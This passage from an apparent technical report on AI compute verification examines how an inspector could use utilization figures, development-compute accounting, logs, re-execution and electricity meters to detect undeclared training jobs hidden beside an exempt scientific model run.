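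They acknowledge that this kind of help transfers technology, which may be politically difficult between rival states. They argue that the transfer is limited because training commonly reaches about 50% utilization already and cannot exceed 100%. That holds for a well-tuned language model, but a scientific model at 5% could in principle train ten times faster by reaching 50%. Some of the techniques would also speed up a prohibited model on the same chips. Scher and colleagues' draft restricts research that makes AI training more efficient, so the helpers might need permission.

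The best time for such help is before the main run. The inspector could time a few hundred steps of the operator's code on the declared chips, compare the result with those for similar models, and agree on a reference utilization before the exemption begins. A laboratory with slow software would then learn of the problem while it was still easy to fix. If the software can't be improved, the inspector could accept the lower figure for that one program and sample its training more often.

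## Accounting for failed runs, restarts and hyperparameter sweeps

An agreed utilization figure lets the inspector explain the chip-hours of the run that produced the finished model. The meters also record the other computing the developer did while building the model, which is called development compute. In the protein example, the meters recorded 20,000 chip-hours, of which the final run took 12,640. Even if re-execution rules out slow software, ordinary trial and error could account for the other 7,360.

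| Entry | How large it can be | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Work lost since the last checkpoint | About 4% in the crash example below | The same training steps appear twice in the log |
| Idle time during restarts | About 4% in the same example | Hardware error reports, a gap in the log, a drop in power |
| Abandoned runs | Up to a whole run each | Checkpoints, and a loss record that stops early |
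| Hyperparameter sweeps | Together with abandoned runs, several times the final run | Many short logs, if the operator kept them |
| Evaluation | About 3% for the protein model | Checkpoints, test data and scores |

A hyperparameter sweep is a series of short training runs that differ only in their settings, such as how far each step moves the parameters. The developer keeps the best settings and usually throws the trial models away.

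Evaluation is the easiest entry to check because the inspector can load a checkpoint, repeat the test and see whether the score matches. It needs only the forward pass, which takes a third of the compute of training per token. Testing the protein model on 2 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so doing it at 50 checkpoints would add 3% to the training compute. Models that build a structure in hundreds of steps need more compute to evaluate.

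Abandoned runs are larger but few. If the operator abandoned a first attempt at the protein model after three of its five epochs, that attempt would have used about 7,580 chip-hours and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, enough to explain the whole surplus. It should have left checkpoints, which the inspector can sample in the same way as those of the final run.

### Crashes in a thousand-chip run

Suppose 1,000 chips train one model for 50 days and the job fails 100 times, or twice a day. Each failure loses half an hour of work, and recovery takes another half hour. All 1,000 chips work on each step together, so a fault in one normally stops the rest, and each failure wastes 1,000 chip-hours. Together, the failures waste 100,000 of the run's 1.2 million chip-hours, or about 8%.

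At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100-hours could supply 1.4 × 10²³ operations. That is too much to accept on trust, because it exceeds what Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows for further training of an existing model.

*Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (2026) adds a third loss, the time spent saving checkpoints. Its expected loss for one job is

loss = checkpoint saving + (1 − pⁿ) × (work lost + restart)

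where p is the chance that the job survives from one checkpoint to the next and n is the number of intervals. Losing half an hour per crash implies a checkpoint every hour, because a crash comes on average halfway through an interval. If each save stops training for a minute, 1,200 saves take another 20,000 chip-hours, or 1.7%.

The interval between checkpoints matters more than the time spent saving them. With a checkpoint every six hours, the average crash would lose three hours of work, and 100 crashes would lose 300,000 chip-hours, a quarter of the total. An operator could get a large crash allowance by declaring infrequent checkpoints, so the inspector should agree on the interval before training starts.

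Crash losses fall quickly as clusters get smaller. At the example's assumed rate of one failure per 12,000 chip-hours, the protein model's run on 64 chips has about a 65% chance of crashing at least once, and each crash wastes 64 chip-hours, or 0.5% of the run. The job would have to crash about 16 times in a little over eight days to lose 8%. Most exempt scientific runs will probably be closer to this size, so an inspector shouldn't give them an allowance based on frontier clusters.

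A loss of 8% looks realistic for large clusters. Reflection AI's utilization figures for Beam imply that restarts reduced its throughput by roughly a seventh. For Llama 3.1 405B, the gap between the utilization Meta measured and the utilization implied by its chip-hours is consistent with losses of 3% to 19%, although later training stages probably account for some of the gap. Both estimates are indirect because they aren't based on failure counts or measured recovery times.

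The inspector can check a claimed restart against a meter that the operator doesn't control, because idle chips draw far less power than chips in training. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of over 600 watts per chip while a language model trained, and just over 100 watts while it saved a checkpoint. If an operator declares a half-hour restart and the power never drops, the chips were doing something other than restarting.

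Work lost in a crash is harder to detect from outside because the chips were running at full power. But after the restart, the software has to repeat the steps since the last checkpoint, so the log should contain those steps twice, with nearly the same losses. The inspector can rerun a few of them.

### How much developers use outside the final run

The best measurements come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its language models and details of how it trained them. The company figures below come from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI.

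| Developer | What the share measures | Share outside final runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2, models up to 13 billion parameters | Electricity | 33% |
| The same models | GPU-hours | 41% |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 82% |
| MiniMax, a Chinese AI company | Spending on research compute | 77% |
| Z.ai, a Chinese AI company | Spending on research compute | 88% |
| OpenAI, in 2024 | Spending on research compute | 90% |

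Morrison and colleagues (2025) logged GPU power several times a second on one server in each run and scaled up the measurements to cover the other servers. The 813 development runs used 680,000 of the 1.65 million GPU-hours and 459 megawatt-hours of electricity, compared with 913 megawatt-hours for the final runs.

The split between final runs and development was partly a matter of choice. The final runs included six models that Ai2 trained for internal experiments and never released, which used about 84 megawatt-hours. Counting them as development would raise development's share of the electricity from 33% to 40%, so an inspector and an operator could honestly disagree by that much.

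In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) repeated the exercise for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Development took 6.85 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 4.6 hours for every hour of final training. This excludes 4.9 million GPU-hours spent generating training data on another supercomputer. The paper gives development's share in the earlier study as about 50% of total compute, but that figure was the ratio of development electricity to final-run electricity. Measured in GPU-hours, development's share of the total rose from 41% to 82%.

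Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Development made up 68.5% of the GPU-hours for pre-training, the first and largest stage, and more than 91% for every later stage. Many scientific models have only a stage similar to pre-training, so 68.5% may be the better estimate for them. In addition to the 12,640 chip-hours for its final run, the protein model would need about 27,000 for development at a 68.5% share, or about 58,000 at 82%. The example's surplus of 7,360 chip-hours is much smaller than either estimate.

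Denain and Wu used spending figures instead of metered data. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the operations used to train each company's released models, converted them to dollars with assumed utilizations and rental prices, and treated the remaining spending as research. That remainder includes not only failed runs and sweeps but also basic research, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The estimates are also rough. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

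Spending and chip-hours both overstate the amount of computation done during development. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of debugging, failed jobs and waiting between runs. The inspector will therefore need a lower reference utilization for trials than for the main run, and relying on it carries the same risk in both cases.

All six shares come from companies and institutes that mainly build general-purpose models, and they may not apply to scientific models. A protein model with one training stage should need fewer experiments than Olmo 3, but a team inventing a new kind of network may need more. Published training times often cover a single run, as AlphaFold 2's eleven days do, so they can't be used to check whether the shares apply.

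### What the Commission's guidelines leave out

An operator that sells AI models in Europe may already have a compute figure prepared under the European Commission's guidelines. The inspector can't compare that figure directly with a meter reading, because the guidelines were written for the AI Act, which uses compute as a proxy for a model's capability. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Discarded experiments don't make a model more capable, but they still use chip time.

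For most models, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For models that may pose systemic risk, they count a cumulative total, which also includes generating synthetic data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. But even the cumulative total may leave out:

- exploratory research that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans"
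- failed experiments in generating synthetic data
- evaluations and safety testing
- the training of helper models, such as those that score another model's answers
- the training of a larger model whose outputs the new one learns from
- arithmetic that the chips repeat to save memory

If a developer divided its compute as Olmo 3 did, a figure prepared this way would cover roughly the 1.49 million GPU-hours of final training, while the meters would have recorded 8.34 million. The developer could follow every rule and still appear to have about 6.85 million GPU-hours of unexplained compute.

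The guidelines also allow an error of 30% in the reported estimate. For an exempt run of 10²⁴ FLOP, that is 3 × 10²³ FLOP, three times the draft treaty's limit for further training.

It isn't clear whether an automated hyperparameter sweep counts towards the European figure. The exclusion assumes that people run the experiments and learn from them. If software tries hundreds of settings and passes the best ones straight to the final run, no human has learnt anything, and a strict reader might count the sweep. The guidelines don't address work lost in a crash either. The operator's simplest solution is to start with the European figure and add each excluded item on a separate line, in both chip-hours and FLOP.

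### Why sweeps are the hardest entry to confirm

Ai2's 813 development runs in the 2025 accounting averaged about 840 GPU-hours. At 40% utilization, a run of that size performs 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, about an eighth of the draft treaty's reporting threshold. All 813 together come to 9.7 × 10²³ operations, almost the treaty's ceiling for a single run, but a rule applied to each job separately would miss nearly all of this compute.

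The inspector can calculate from the model and the dataset how much compute the final run should have taken, but no formula gives the right number of trials, so there is also nothing to compare the total with. Suppose the protein team wanted to choose four settings, with five candidate values for each. Trying every combination takes 625 runs, while an experienced engineer might manage with 40. If each trial lasts 1% as long as the final run, the difference is about 74,000 chip-hours, or 10²³ FLOP. Either approach could lead to the same settings and the same model, so the inspector can't tell from the finished model how many trials the team ran.

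A developer has no reason to keep the weights of a model rejected in a hyperparameter sweep, and may record only its final score. Some trials also fail within minutes, so irregular or incomplete logs are normal even when the developer is honest.

An operator might also split a large job into pieces the size of sweep trials. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that such splitting can probably be detected, under realistic assumptions about what cloud companies can observe. Detection is difficult within a declared sweep, which should contain hundreds of small, similar jobs anyway. But sweep trials are independent, whereas each later piece of a divided run has to start from the parameters that an earlier piece produced. The inspector can therefore require every trial to start from a declared random seed or checkpoint, and test whether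 it did.

The number of trials is likely to grow. Morrison and colleagues expect developers to use more compute for experiments because of automated research tools, which use language models to improve training recipes.

### A development budget fixed in advance

Agreeing on a chip-hour budget for development before the exemption begins can limit the problem. The inspector then doesn't have to judge afterwards whether 625 trials were reasonable, and any undeclared job inside the budget can be no larger than the budget.

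A development budget tight enough to provide that protection alone would be hard to work within. To keep a hidden job below 10²² FLOP, the protein team could be allowed at most 7,020 chip-hours for development, or 56% of its final run. Ai2 used about 70% for development in its 2025 accounting and 217% for Olmo 3's pre-training. For an exempt run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a development budget of just 10% would leave room for a hidden job of 10²³ FLOP.

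Past shares are a poor basis for setting the figure, since the ratio at one institute rose more than sixfold between two generations of models. Using a lower figure for a team that is repeating a published design may not be safe either. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive on whether companies behind the frontier, which can learn from the leaders' work, spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax's share was larger than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was similar to OpenAI's.

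The inspector could instead release the budget in instalments, each depending on a satisfactory account of the last. A team that needs more trials would have to ask before running them. This would slow honest research somewhat, but an operator could no longer explain a surplus by claiming, after the meters had been read, that it forgot to report a sweep.

### Logs and checkpoints for every trial

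Dean and Larsen would have companies record the owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets of each research job. The record would also link the job to any AI agent that started it and to any further jobs it launched, so an auditor could trace an automated sweep back to its origin. Idle chips would get their own category, covering spares, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

For an exemption, the timing of the entry matters as much as its contents. If operators have to file each entry before the job starts, with a fingerprint of the code and settings, they can't add entries later to match the meter reading. They can still file entries for trials that never run, so the inspector also needs evidence from the job itself.

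Checkpoints provide some evidence of the trials. If each were 36 gigabytes, like the protein model's, one checkpoint from each of 813 trials would fill 29 terabytes, a modest amount of storage for a data centre. Two checkpoints per trial, one near the start and one at the end, would be more useful because the inspector could test the work done between them.

A working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, proposes evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's logs. Devices on the network cables would record traffic between machines in enough detail to identify each forward pass, and when and on which hardware it ran. This would be useful for sweeps because it covers jobs that the operator would otherwise discard. However, a trial that fits on one server may send little over the network, so the inspector might need additional sensors for it.

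### Random re-execution of trials

With logs and checkpoints, the inspector can rerun a sample of the trials. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish descriptions of about 30 projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If an inspector drew trials the same way, an operator could not lower the chance of detection by combining false hours into one large entry or splitting them into hundreds of small ones. If a share f of the development chip-hours is false and every false entry fails when rerun, the chance of catching at least one in k draws is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

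| Final run | Undeclared job | Share of development chip-hours | Chance of detection with 30 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model, 1.8 × 10²² FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 12% | 98% |
| Exempt run, 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 2.2% | 48% |
| Exempt run, 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 0.2% | 6% |

The table assumes 4.6 chip-hours of development for each chip-hour in the final run, the same ratio as Olmo 3, and 40% utilization throughout. Thirty draws are more than enough for the protein model. The largest exempt run would need about 1,380 draws for a 95% chance of finding a job of 10²² FLOP.

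Checking that many trials is feasible only if the inspector reruns a small part of each. Repeating whole trials, at 840 chip-hours each, would take over 1.1 million chip-hours, about a third of the development compute being checked. The inspector could avoid most of this compute by rerunning only a few minutes of each trial between two checkpoints. If the operator kept no checkpoints, the inspector could repeat the first steps from the declared random seed, but this would show only that the trial began as declared, not that it ran for as long as logged.

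### A separate cluster for trials

The last control relies on the hardware. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips with limited connections to the outside can't take part in a larger training run, even if their declared workloads are incomplete or inefficient. An operator could run its sweeps on a small cluster with such limited connections, and the inspector would have much less need to confirm each sweep. The main machines would then run only the final training and its restarts, which are far easier to account for.

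The trial cluster would have to be very small to be harmless by itself. Even 16 H100s using 16-bit numbers can reach 10²² FLOP in about 15 days and 10²³ in about five months. The inspector would still have to sample the trials or limit how long the cluster can run.

Sixteen chips would be enough for some honest teams but not for others. The protein model's 27,000 chip-hours of development would take about ten weeks on 16 chips. Ai2's 680,000 would take almost five years, and about 70% of the environmental impact of that development came from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the largest Ai2 trained. Some trials also have to run on the main cluster, because a team can't find out how its software behaves on 1,000 chips by testing it on 16. These full-scale trials should be few enough for the inspector to treat each as a separate run, with its own declaration and checkpoints.

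Trials should also stay off any machines the operator declares for evaluation or for running the finished model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a monitor that learns the electrical pattern of declared work and flags anything unlike it. When the researchers added a little legitimate training to the readings it learned from, the monitor began to miss hidden training. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so an inspector would have had no warning of the failure.

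## What total energy use can and cannot rule out

The operator supplies the logs and checkpoints of trials, but a sealed electricity meter gives the inspector a figure that does not come from the operator. That figure is good evidence of how long the chips were busy, though much weaker evidence of how many operations they performed.

### The simple check on a published run

The electricity that a training run should use is

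site energy = chip-hours × average power per chip × server overhead × building overhead

Morrison and colleagues published all four numbers for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Pre-training took 1,050,287 H100-hours, and the chips drew about 649 watts each on average. Including the rest of the servers and the network multiplies the chips' energy use by 1.74, and including cooling and other building losses multiplies it again by 1.2. The total is 1.42 million kilowatt-hours, or an average of 1.36 kilowatts per chip.

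Olmo's energy use per chip-hour is a third higher than the first section's rule of thumb, which assumes one kilowatt per chip. At Olmo's rate, the protein model's 12,640 chip-hours should take about 17,100 kilowatt-hours instead of 12,600. An inspector who assumed one kilowatt per chip would find 4,500 kilowatt-hours more than expected and might wrongly suspect a second job.

The Olmo figures illustrate the calculation but don't test it, because Morrison and colleagues calculated the site's energy from the chips' power readings and did not compare it with an electricity bill. The 1.74 factor is a general estimate from Epoch AI, and the 1.2 came from the company that hosts the machines. An inspector would need both figures for the site being inspected.

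The average power needs measuring too. Meta's reports on its Llama models assumed that every chip drew full power throughout training. For the Olmo run, the same assumption would put power at 700 watts per chip and total energy 8% above the figure based on the measured average. By the 6ND rule, the run took about 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so that extra energy could have supported another 9 × 10²² FLOP at the same efficiency. This is close to the draft treaty's limit for further training of an existing model.

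Average power per chip in one stage of training can be a badly wrong estimate for another. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, some chips generated answers and others adjusted the model based on how good those answers were. The second group spent about 75% of the time waiting and drew 130 to 220 watts each. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, these chips ran for a combined 27,400 hours and accounted for about 12,100 kilowatt-hours at the site. At 649 watts each, they would have accounted for 37,100 kilowatt-hours.

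Even the chip-hours can be ambiguous. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model with 70 billion parameters, estimates that pre-training used 5 million kilowatt-hours. The estimate assumes that 4,096 modules (each an AI chip and its companion processor) ran at 560 watts for 90 days, which is 8.8 million chip-hours. But the report also gives about 6 million chip-hours for the main run, excluding failures and downtime. At 560 watts per module, that comes to only 3.4 million kilowatt-hours, so an inspector who compared the lower chip-hour figure with the energy estimate would find a gap of 1.6 million kilowatt-hours.

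### The same weather model at different energy costs

Power figures from language models are a poor guide to the power use of scientific models. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues, 2025) measured the training of FourCastNet, a weather model. On H100s, it used 260 to 280 watts per GPU, including CPU power, which is less than half of what Olmo's GPUs alone drew.

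They also trained the model on different numbers of chips, with the same data and the same number of examples per update:

| Chips | Chip-hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 H100s | 421 | 115.6 kWh |
| 16 H100s | 516 | 145.3 kWh |
| 4 A100s | 560 | 120.7 kWh |
| 16 A100s | 693 | 144.9 kWh |

The training required the same number of operations in all four cases. Spreading it over 16 H100s instead of four used 26% more energy, because each chip did less work between data exchanges with the others. Moving from A100s to H100s cut the chip-hours by a quarter but changed the energy by less than 5%. Three repeats of another FourCastNet run with identical settings differed in energy by about 4%.

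An operator who declared 16 H100s but trained on four would therefore have a fifth of the expected energy to spare. The inspector should be able to find the number of chips used in the job log. To find the average power, the inspector could record electricity as well as time during the short test of the operator's code described earlier, before the main run. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's power use from its design as an unsolved problem, so measuring it is safer.

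If the simple check uses a measured average and the energy total matches, there was probably no large group of unlisted chips on the same supply, and the operator didn't present long idle periods as training. The check can also expose declared epochs that never ran, but only if the chips stood idle instead, because the energy total may look normal if they did other work.

### Whether power reveals utilization

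The protein model's 20,000 metered chip-hours could reflect training at 25% utilization, or training at 40% utilization with the remaining hours spent on a second job. A chip draws more power when it does more arithmetic, so total energy use might distinguish the two.

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* measured this relation in almost 3,000 short training runs on six types of chip. Power rose roughly linearly with model utilization, by about 4.5 watts per percentage point on the A100. Raising utilization from 25% to 40% would therefore add about 67 watts per chip, or some 1,340 kilowatt-hours over 20,000 chip-hours. Predictions of the A100's power were off by 11% on average, or 33 watts on a chip drawing 300 watts. Across the chips tested, the error fell to about 1% when predictions accounted for the number format and batch size.

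If the operator is honest about the format and batch size, energy use could probably settle the question. However, all the tests used language models on a single chip, and nobody was trying to make the energy readings misleading. The relation between energy and computation also broke down at the smallest batch size, one example at a time. Utilization fell below 1.3%, but power stayed at about 60% of its level with 128 examples, so each useful operation took at least 13 times as much energy.

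### Why operations differ in energy

A chip's power is

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

where the overhead is what the chip draws without doing arithmetic. A meter gives only the total on the left. The same reading could come from a few operations that each take a lot of energy, or from many that take little.

Kimpson and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25.

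| What varies | Effect on energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 times |
| Data values | 1.9 times |
| Memory traffic | 1.04 times |
| Voltage | About 1.5 times (assumed, not measured) |

The number format matters most because wider numbers require more circuitry for each multiplication. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) found that an A100 performed about 2.3 times as many operations per unit of energy with 16-bit numbers as with the reduced 32-bit format TF32. The ratio was 2.6 on the newer H800 chip.

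Declaring the number format doesn't always determine the energy use. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) tested software that performs 32-bit multiplications as a series of 16-bit ones. On Nvidia's GB200, this was about 40% more energy-efficient for large matrices than the chip's own 32-bit arithmetic. A user can turn it on with one setting, without changing the program, so the inspector has to check that setting as well as the code.

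Data values affect energy use because a circuit uses most of its energy when bits switch between 0 and 1. Multiplying varied numbers causes much more switching than repeatedly multiplying zeros. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that an A100's power varied by up to 67% when they changed only the values in the matrices. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* reports power differences of up to 100 watts between constant and random data on the H100 and H200.

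The values can even affect how long a calculation takes. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that otherwise identical multiplications on Nvidia's B300 took different times with different values. The report doesn't establish the cause, but it shows elsewhere that some very large multiplications push the chip to its power limit, which slows its clock.

Memory traffic had little effect in Kimpson and colleagues' tests because large matrix multiplications use each number many times after fetching it. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which estimates the energy language models use to answer requests, assumes that an H100 uses 0.52 picojoules per 16-bit operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit fetched from memory. At those values, fetching a 16-bit number takes as much energy as about 360 operations. A weather or molecular model that uses each number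 only a few times could therefore need many times more energy per operation than a language model. Kimpson and colleagues expect memory traffic to matter much more for such programs.

Energy per operation scales with the square of the voltage, so it rises by a factor of about 1.5 when the voltage goes from 10% below normal to 10% above. Chips run at a higher voltage when their clocks run faster, and the operator can choose the clock speed. According to *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026), software can set the A100's clock to any of 80 levels between 210 and 1,410 megahertz.

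### How much hidden work an energy total permits

Kimpson and colleagues used this uncertainty to calculate the most extra work the machine could do before its energy use exceeded what an honest run might have needed. They assume that the inspector trusts the meter and has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran in the declared number format, and that the operator controls everything else.

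An honest run can use at most

highest honest energy = r_high × D + O_high

where D is the number of declared operations, r_high is the most energy that each could take, and O_high is the highest plausible overhead. A run with H hidden operations uses

actual energy = r × D + r_hidden × H + O

The inspector has no grounds for suspicion as long as the actual energy is no higher than the highest honest energy. There is most room for hidden work when the declared operations and the overhead both use as little energy as possible (r_low and O_low), and each hidden operation does too. Rearranging gives the energy limit:

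H ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × D + (O_high − O_low)] ÷ r_hidden

The first term grows with the declared work, so the more work an operator declares, the more energy the inspector has to allow for, and the more energy could go to undeclared work instead.

The chip's spare capacity also limits hidden work. The section on hardware utilization gives this limit as (1 − h) × γ, where h is the declared work's share of capacity and γ is the hidden format's peak rate divided by the declared format's. The bound on hidden work is the smaller of the energy and capacity limits. Kimpson and colleagues express it as a share of the operations the machine could perform at its peak rate in the declared format, so it can exceed 1 if the hidden work uses a faster format.

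### The A100 case

Kimpson and colleagues measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation for an A100 doing declared work with 16-bit numbers. Hidden work with 8-bit numbers took as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation. The overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts, the idle-power range given earlier.

Suppose the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. The A100's peak is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the chip performs 131 trillion declared operations each second. The inspector can't tell whether each took 1.10 or 2.19 picojoules, a difference of 143 watts in total. Adding the uncertain overhead gives 184 watts, enough for about 361 trillion hidden operations per second at 0.51 picojoules each. The remaining 58% of the chip's time has room for nearly the same number, 362 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity.

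At any other level of declared utilization, one of the two limits is lower:

| Declared utilization | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 53% | 1.39 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 1.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The worst case is therefore 1.16, where the hidden operations would outnumber the declared ones by nearly three to one.

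Above 42% hardware utilization, the capacity limit is lower than the energy limit, and an inspector could calculate the capacity limit without a power meter. The protein model's utilization was 53%, so if its chips were A100s, the energy total would not reduce the 4.2 × 10²² hidden operations that the capacity limit allows.

Energy measurements rule out more hidden work when utilization is low. If a scientific model used only 5% of an A100, the capacity limit would allow hidden work of 1.9 times the chip's capacity. The energy limit would reduce that to 0.37 times, which is still about seven times the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues measured the range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation on efficient matrix multiplications. A slow scientific model's energy per operation would probably be less certain, which would raise the energy limit.

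The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound that an operator may not be able to reach. It combines the lowest energy for declared work, hidden work and overhead, and nobody has shown that one run could achieve all three at once. It also assumes that programs reach the chip's published peak rates. If they run only as fast as Kimpson and colleagues' test programs did, the worst case falls to 0.91.

Their experiments also set a minimum for the worst case. In tests where total energy matched that of an honest run, the chip did hidden work equal to 0.41 of its declared-format capacity. Declared utilization was about 22%, at which the formula allows 0.72. The true worst case for an A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is nearly twice the declared work in those tests, so an energy total and a checked number format are not enough to rule out a large second job.

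### What would lower the bound

An inspector who knows more about the declared work, or can safely assume more about the hidden work, can use a narrower range of energy values. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the effect of three such steps, each building on the ones before. The last two columns below show the largest hidden job that the energy total would permit, based on their formula applied to A100s at the protein model's utilization (40% for the model and 53% for the hardware).

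| What the inspector knows or assumes | Worst-case bound | Beside the protein model (1.8 × 10²² FLOP) | Beside an exempt run of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared format | 1.16 | 4.2 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Energy of the declared work, from re-execution at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 1.4 × 10²² | 7.8 × 10²³ |
| Hidden work takes at least as much energy as the measured transformer blocks | 0.071 | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
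| Narrower range for the overhead | 0.059 | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²³ |

Re-executing the declared work with its real data lets the inspector measure how much energy it takes, which removes most of the 143 watts of uncertainty in the example. The inspector's chips won't match the operator's exactly. Measurements on three more A100s agreed with the first to within 2–3%, and Kimpson and colleagues allow for a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation. They haven't measured the difference between chips of different generations or with different cooling. If that difference were 0.2 picojoules per operation, the bound would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

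The larger condition is that the inspector must know the clock speed during the original run. Otherwise, the operator could have run the declared work at a different voltage from the re-execution, which could change energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. The bound would then stay at around 1, so re-execution would make the energy total hardly more informative.

Inspectors don't yet have a deployable way to observe a chip's clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues suggest three possibilities. The chip could send signed reports of its own clock speed, the site could lock all clocks at an agreed setting, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the radio waves that circuits emit at their clock frequency. The inspector could then look up the voltage for that frequency. Until one of these methods works, 0.34 and the two lower figures are what energy checks might achieve later.

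The reduction from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on what the hidden job is. The 0.51 picojoules in the basic bound came from multiplying zeros, which doesn't train a model. As an example of useful work, Kimpson and colleagues measured a transformer block, the repeating unit of most language models, taken from a trained model and converted mainly to 8-bit numbers. On real text it took at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. But they tested only two versions of the block, and they don't claim that all useful computation takes this much energy. An inspector who relied on 0.071 would be assuming that the operator had found no more efficient way to do useful work.

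The last step assumes that the chip is executing declared or hidden work throughout the period. This rules out a cold chip on which no program has started, and so narrows the uncertainty about overhead from 41.2 watts to 31.3. The assumption is the easiest to accept, but it makes little difference. Overhead still accounts for about two thirds of the remaining bound of 0.059, which would fall to 0.030 if the site had a trusted way to measure overhead directly.

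Even with all these conditions met and overhead measured directly, the energy total could not rule out large hidden jobs under the largest exemptions. An exempt run of 10²⁴ FLOP would leave room for about 5 × 10²² hidden operations, five times the size at which the draft treaty starts monitoring. For the protein model, the bound of 0.071 would already rule out a job of that size.

The inspector could instead assume that a hidden job must use 16-bit numbers. Kimpson and colleagues consider this reasonable for training a frontier model, since they don't regard training with 8-bit integers as viable. Assuming 16-bit numbers lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 after re-execution at a known clock speed. The assumption is less safe on newer chips, which can also do arithmetic with 8-bit floating-point numbers, the format used for most of DeepSeek-V3's training.

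### How far the A100 figures apply

All the energy values come from one chip model, running one driver version in one cluster, and energy per operation differs on other chips. Dividing the energy of Olmo 3's larger pre-training run by its 6ND count gives about 2.1 picojoules per operation on H100s, including the energy the chips used while waiting. This is lower than the 2.53 picojoules that Kimpson and colleagues measured for useful hidden work on an A100, even though their figure excludes the chip's background power. An inspector who applied the A100 value to H100s would underestimate how much hidden work was possible.

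The range for the A100 itself may be too narrow. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture* reports an A100 efficiency that works out to about 0.62 picojoules per 16-bit operation, well below the 1.10 in Kimpson and colleagues' range. The difference may be because those tests timed bare multiplication instructions, with little movement of data. If declared work could take so little energy, the worst case would rise from 1.16 to about 1.31.

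Newer chips also have faster low-precision formats, which relax the capacity limit. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 1,926 trillion operations per second on a B200 with 16-bit numbers and 7,700 trillion with 4-bit numbers, so γ could be 4 instead of the A100's 2. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) lists peak rates for Nvidia's Rubin chip of 4,000 and 35,000 trillion, a ratio of almost 9. If these chips had the A100's energy values, the worst case would be about 1.6 for the B200 and 1.9 for Rubin. Their actual energy values will differ, so an inspector would need new measurements for each chip.

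Two problems with the measurements probably make the published bounds too low. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the A100's clock, which stayed within 3% of one speed during the main tests. An operator who could change it freely could vary the energy per operation more widely. They also read energy from the chip's own counter. A meter on the power feed would include conversion losses and some cooling, so the overhead would be less certain.

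There is no bound for a whole site either, because the operator decides how to divide the declared work among its chips. Suppose half the A100s at a site run declared work at 84% utilization and the other half are supposed to be idle. Average utilization is 42%, so if one meter covers them all, the energy and capacity limits, added up across the chips, again allow hidden work of 1.16 times the site's capacity. The uncertainty in the busy chips' energy use could conceal the energy used by hidden work on the idle ones.

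With a separate meter for each chip, the same formula gives 0.32 for a busy chip and 0.26 for an idle one, or 0.29 on average. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that all the chips are alike and that the inspector knows which ones ran the declared work. But it suggests that an inspector would gain more from metering small groups of chips separately and matching each reading to the job log than from making a single site meter more accurate.

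## Looking for a second job in the power trace

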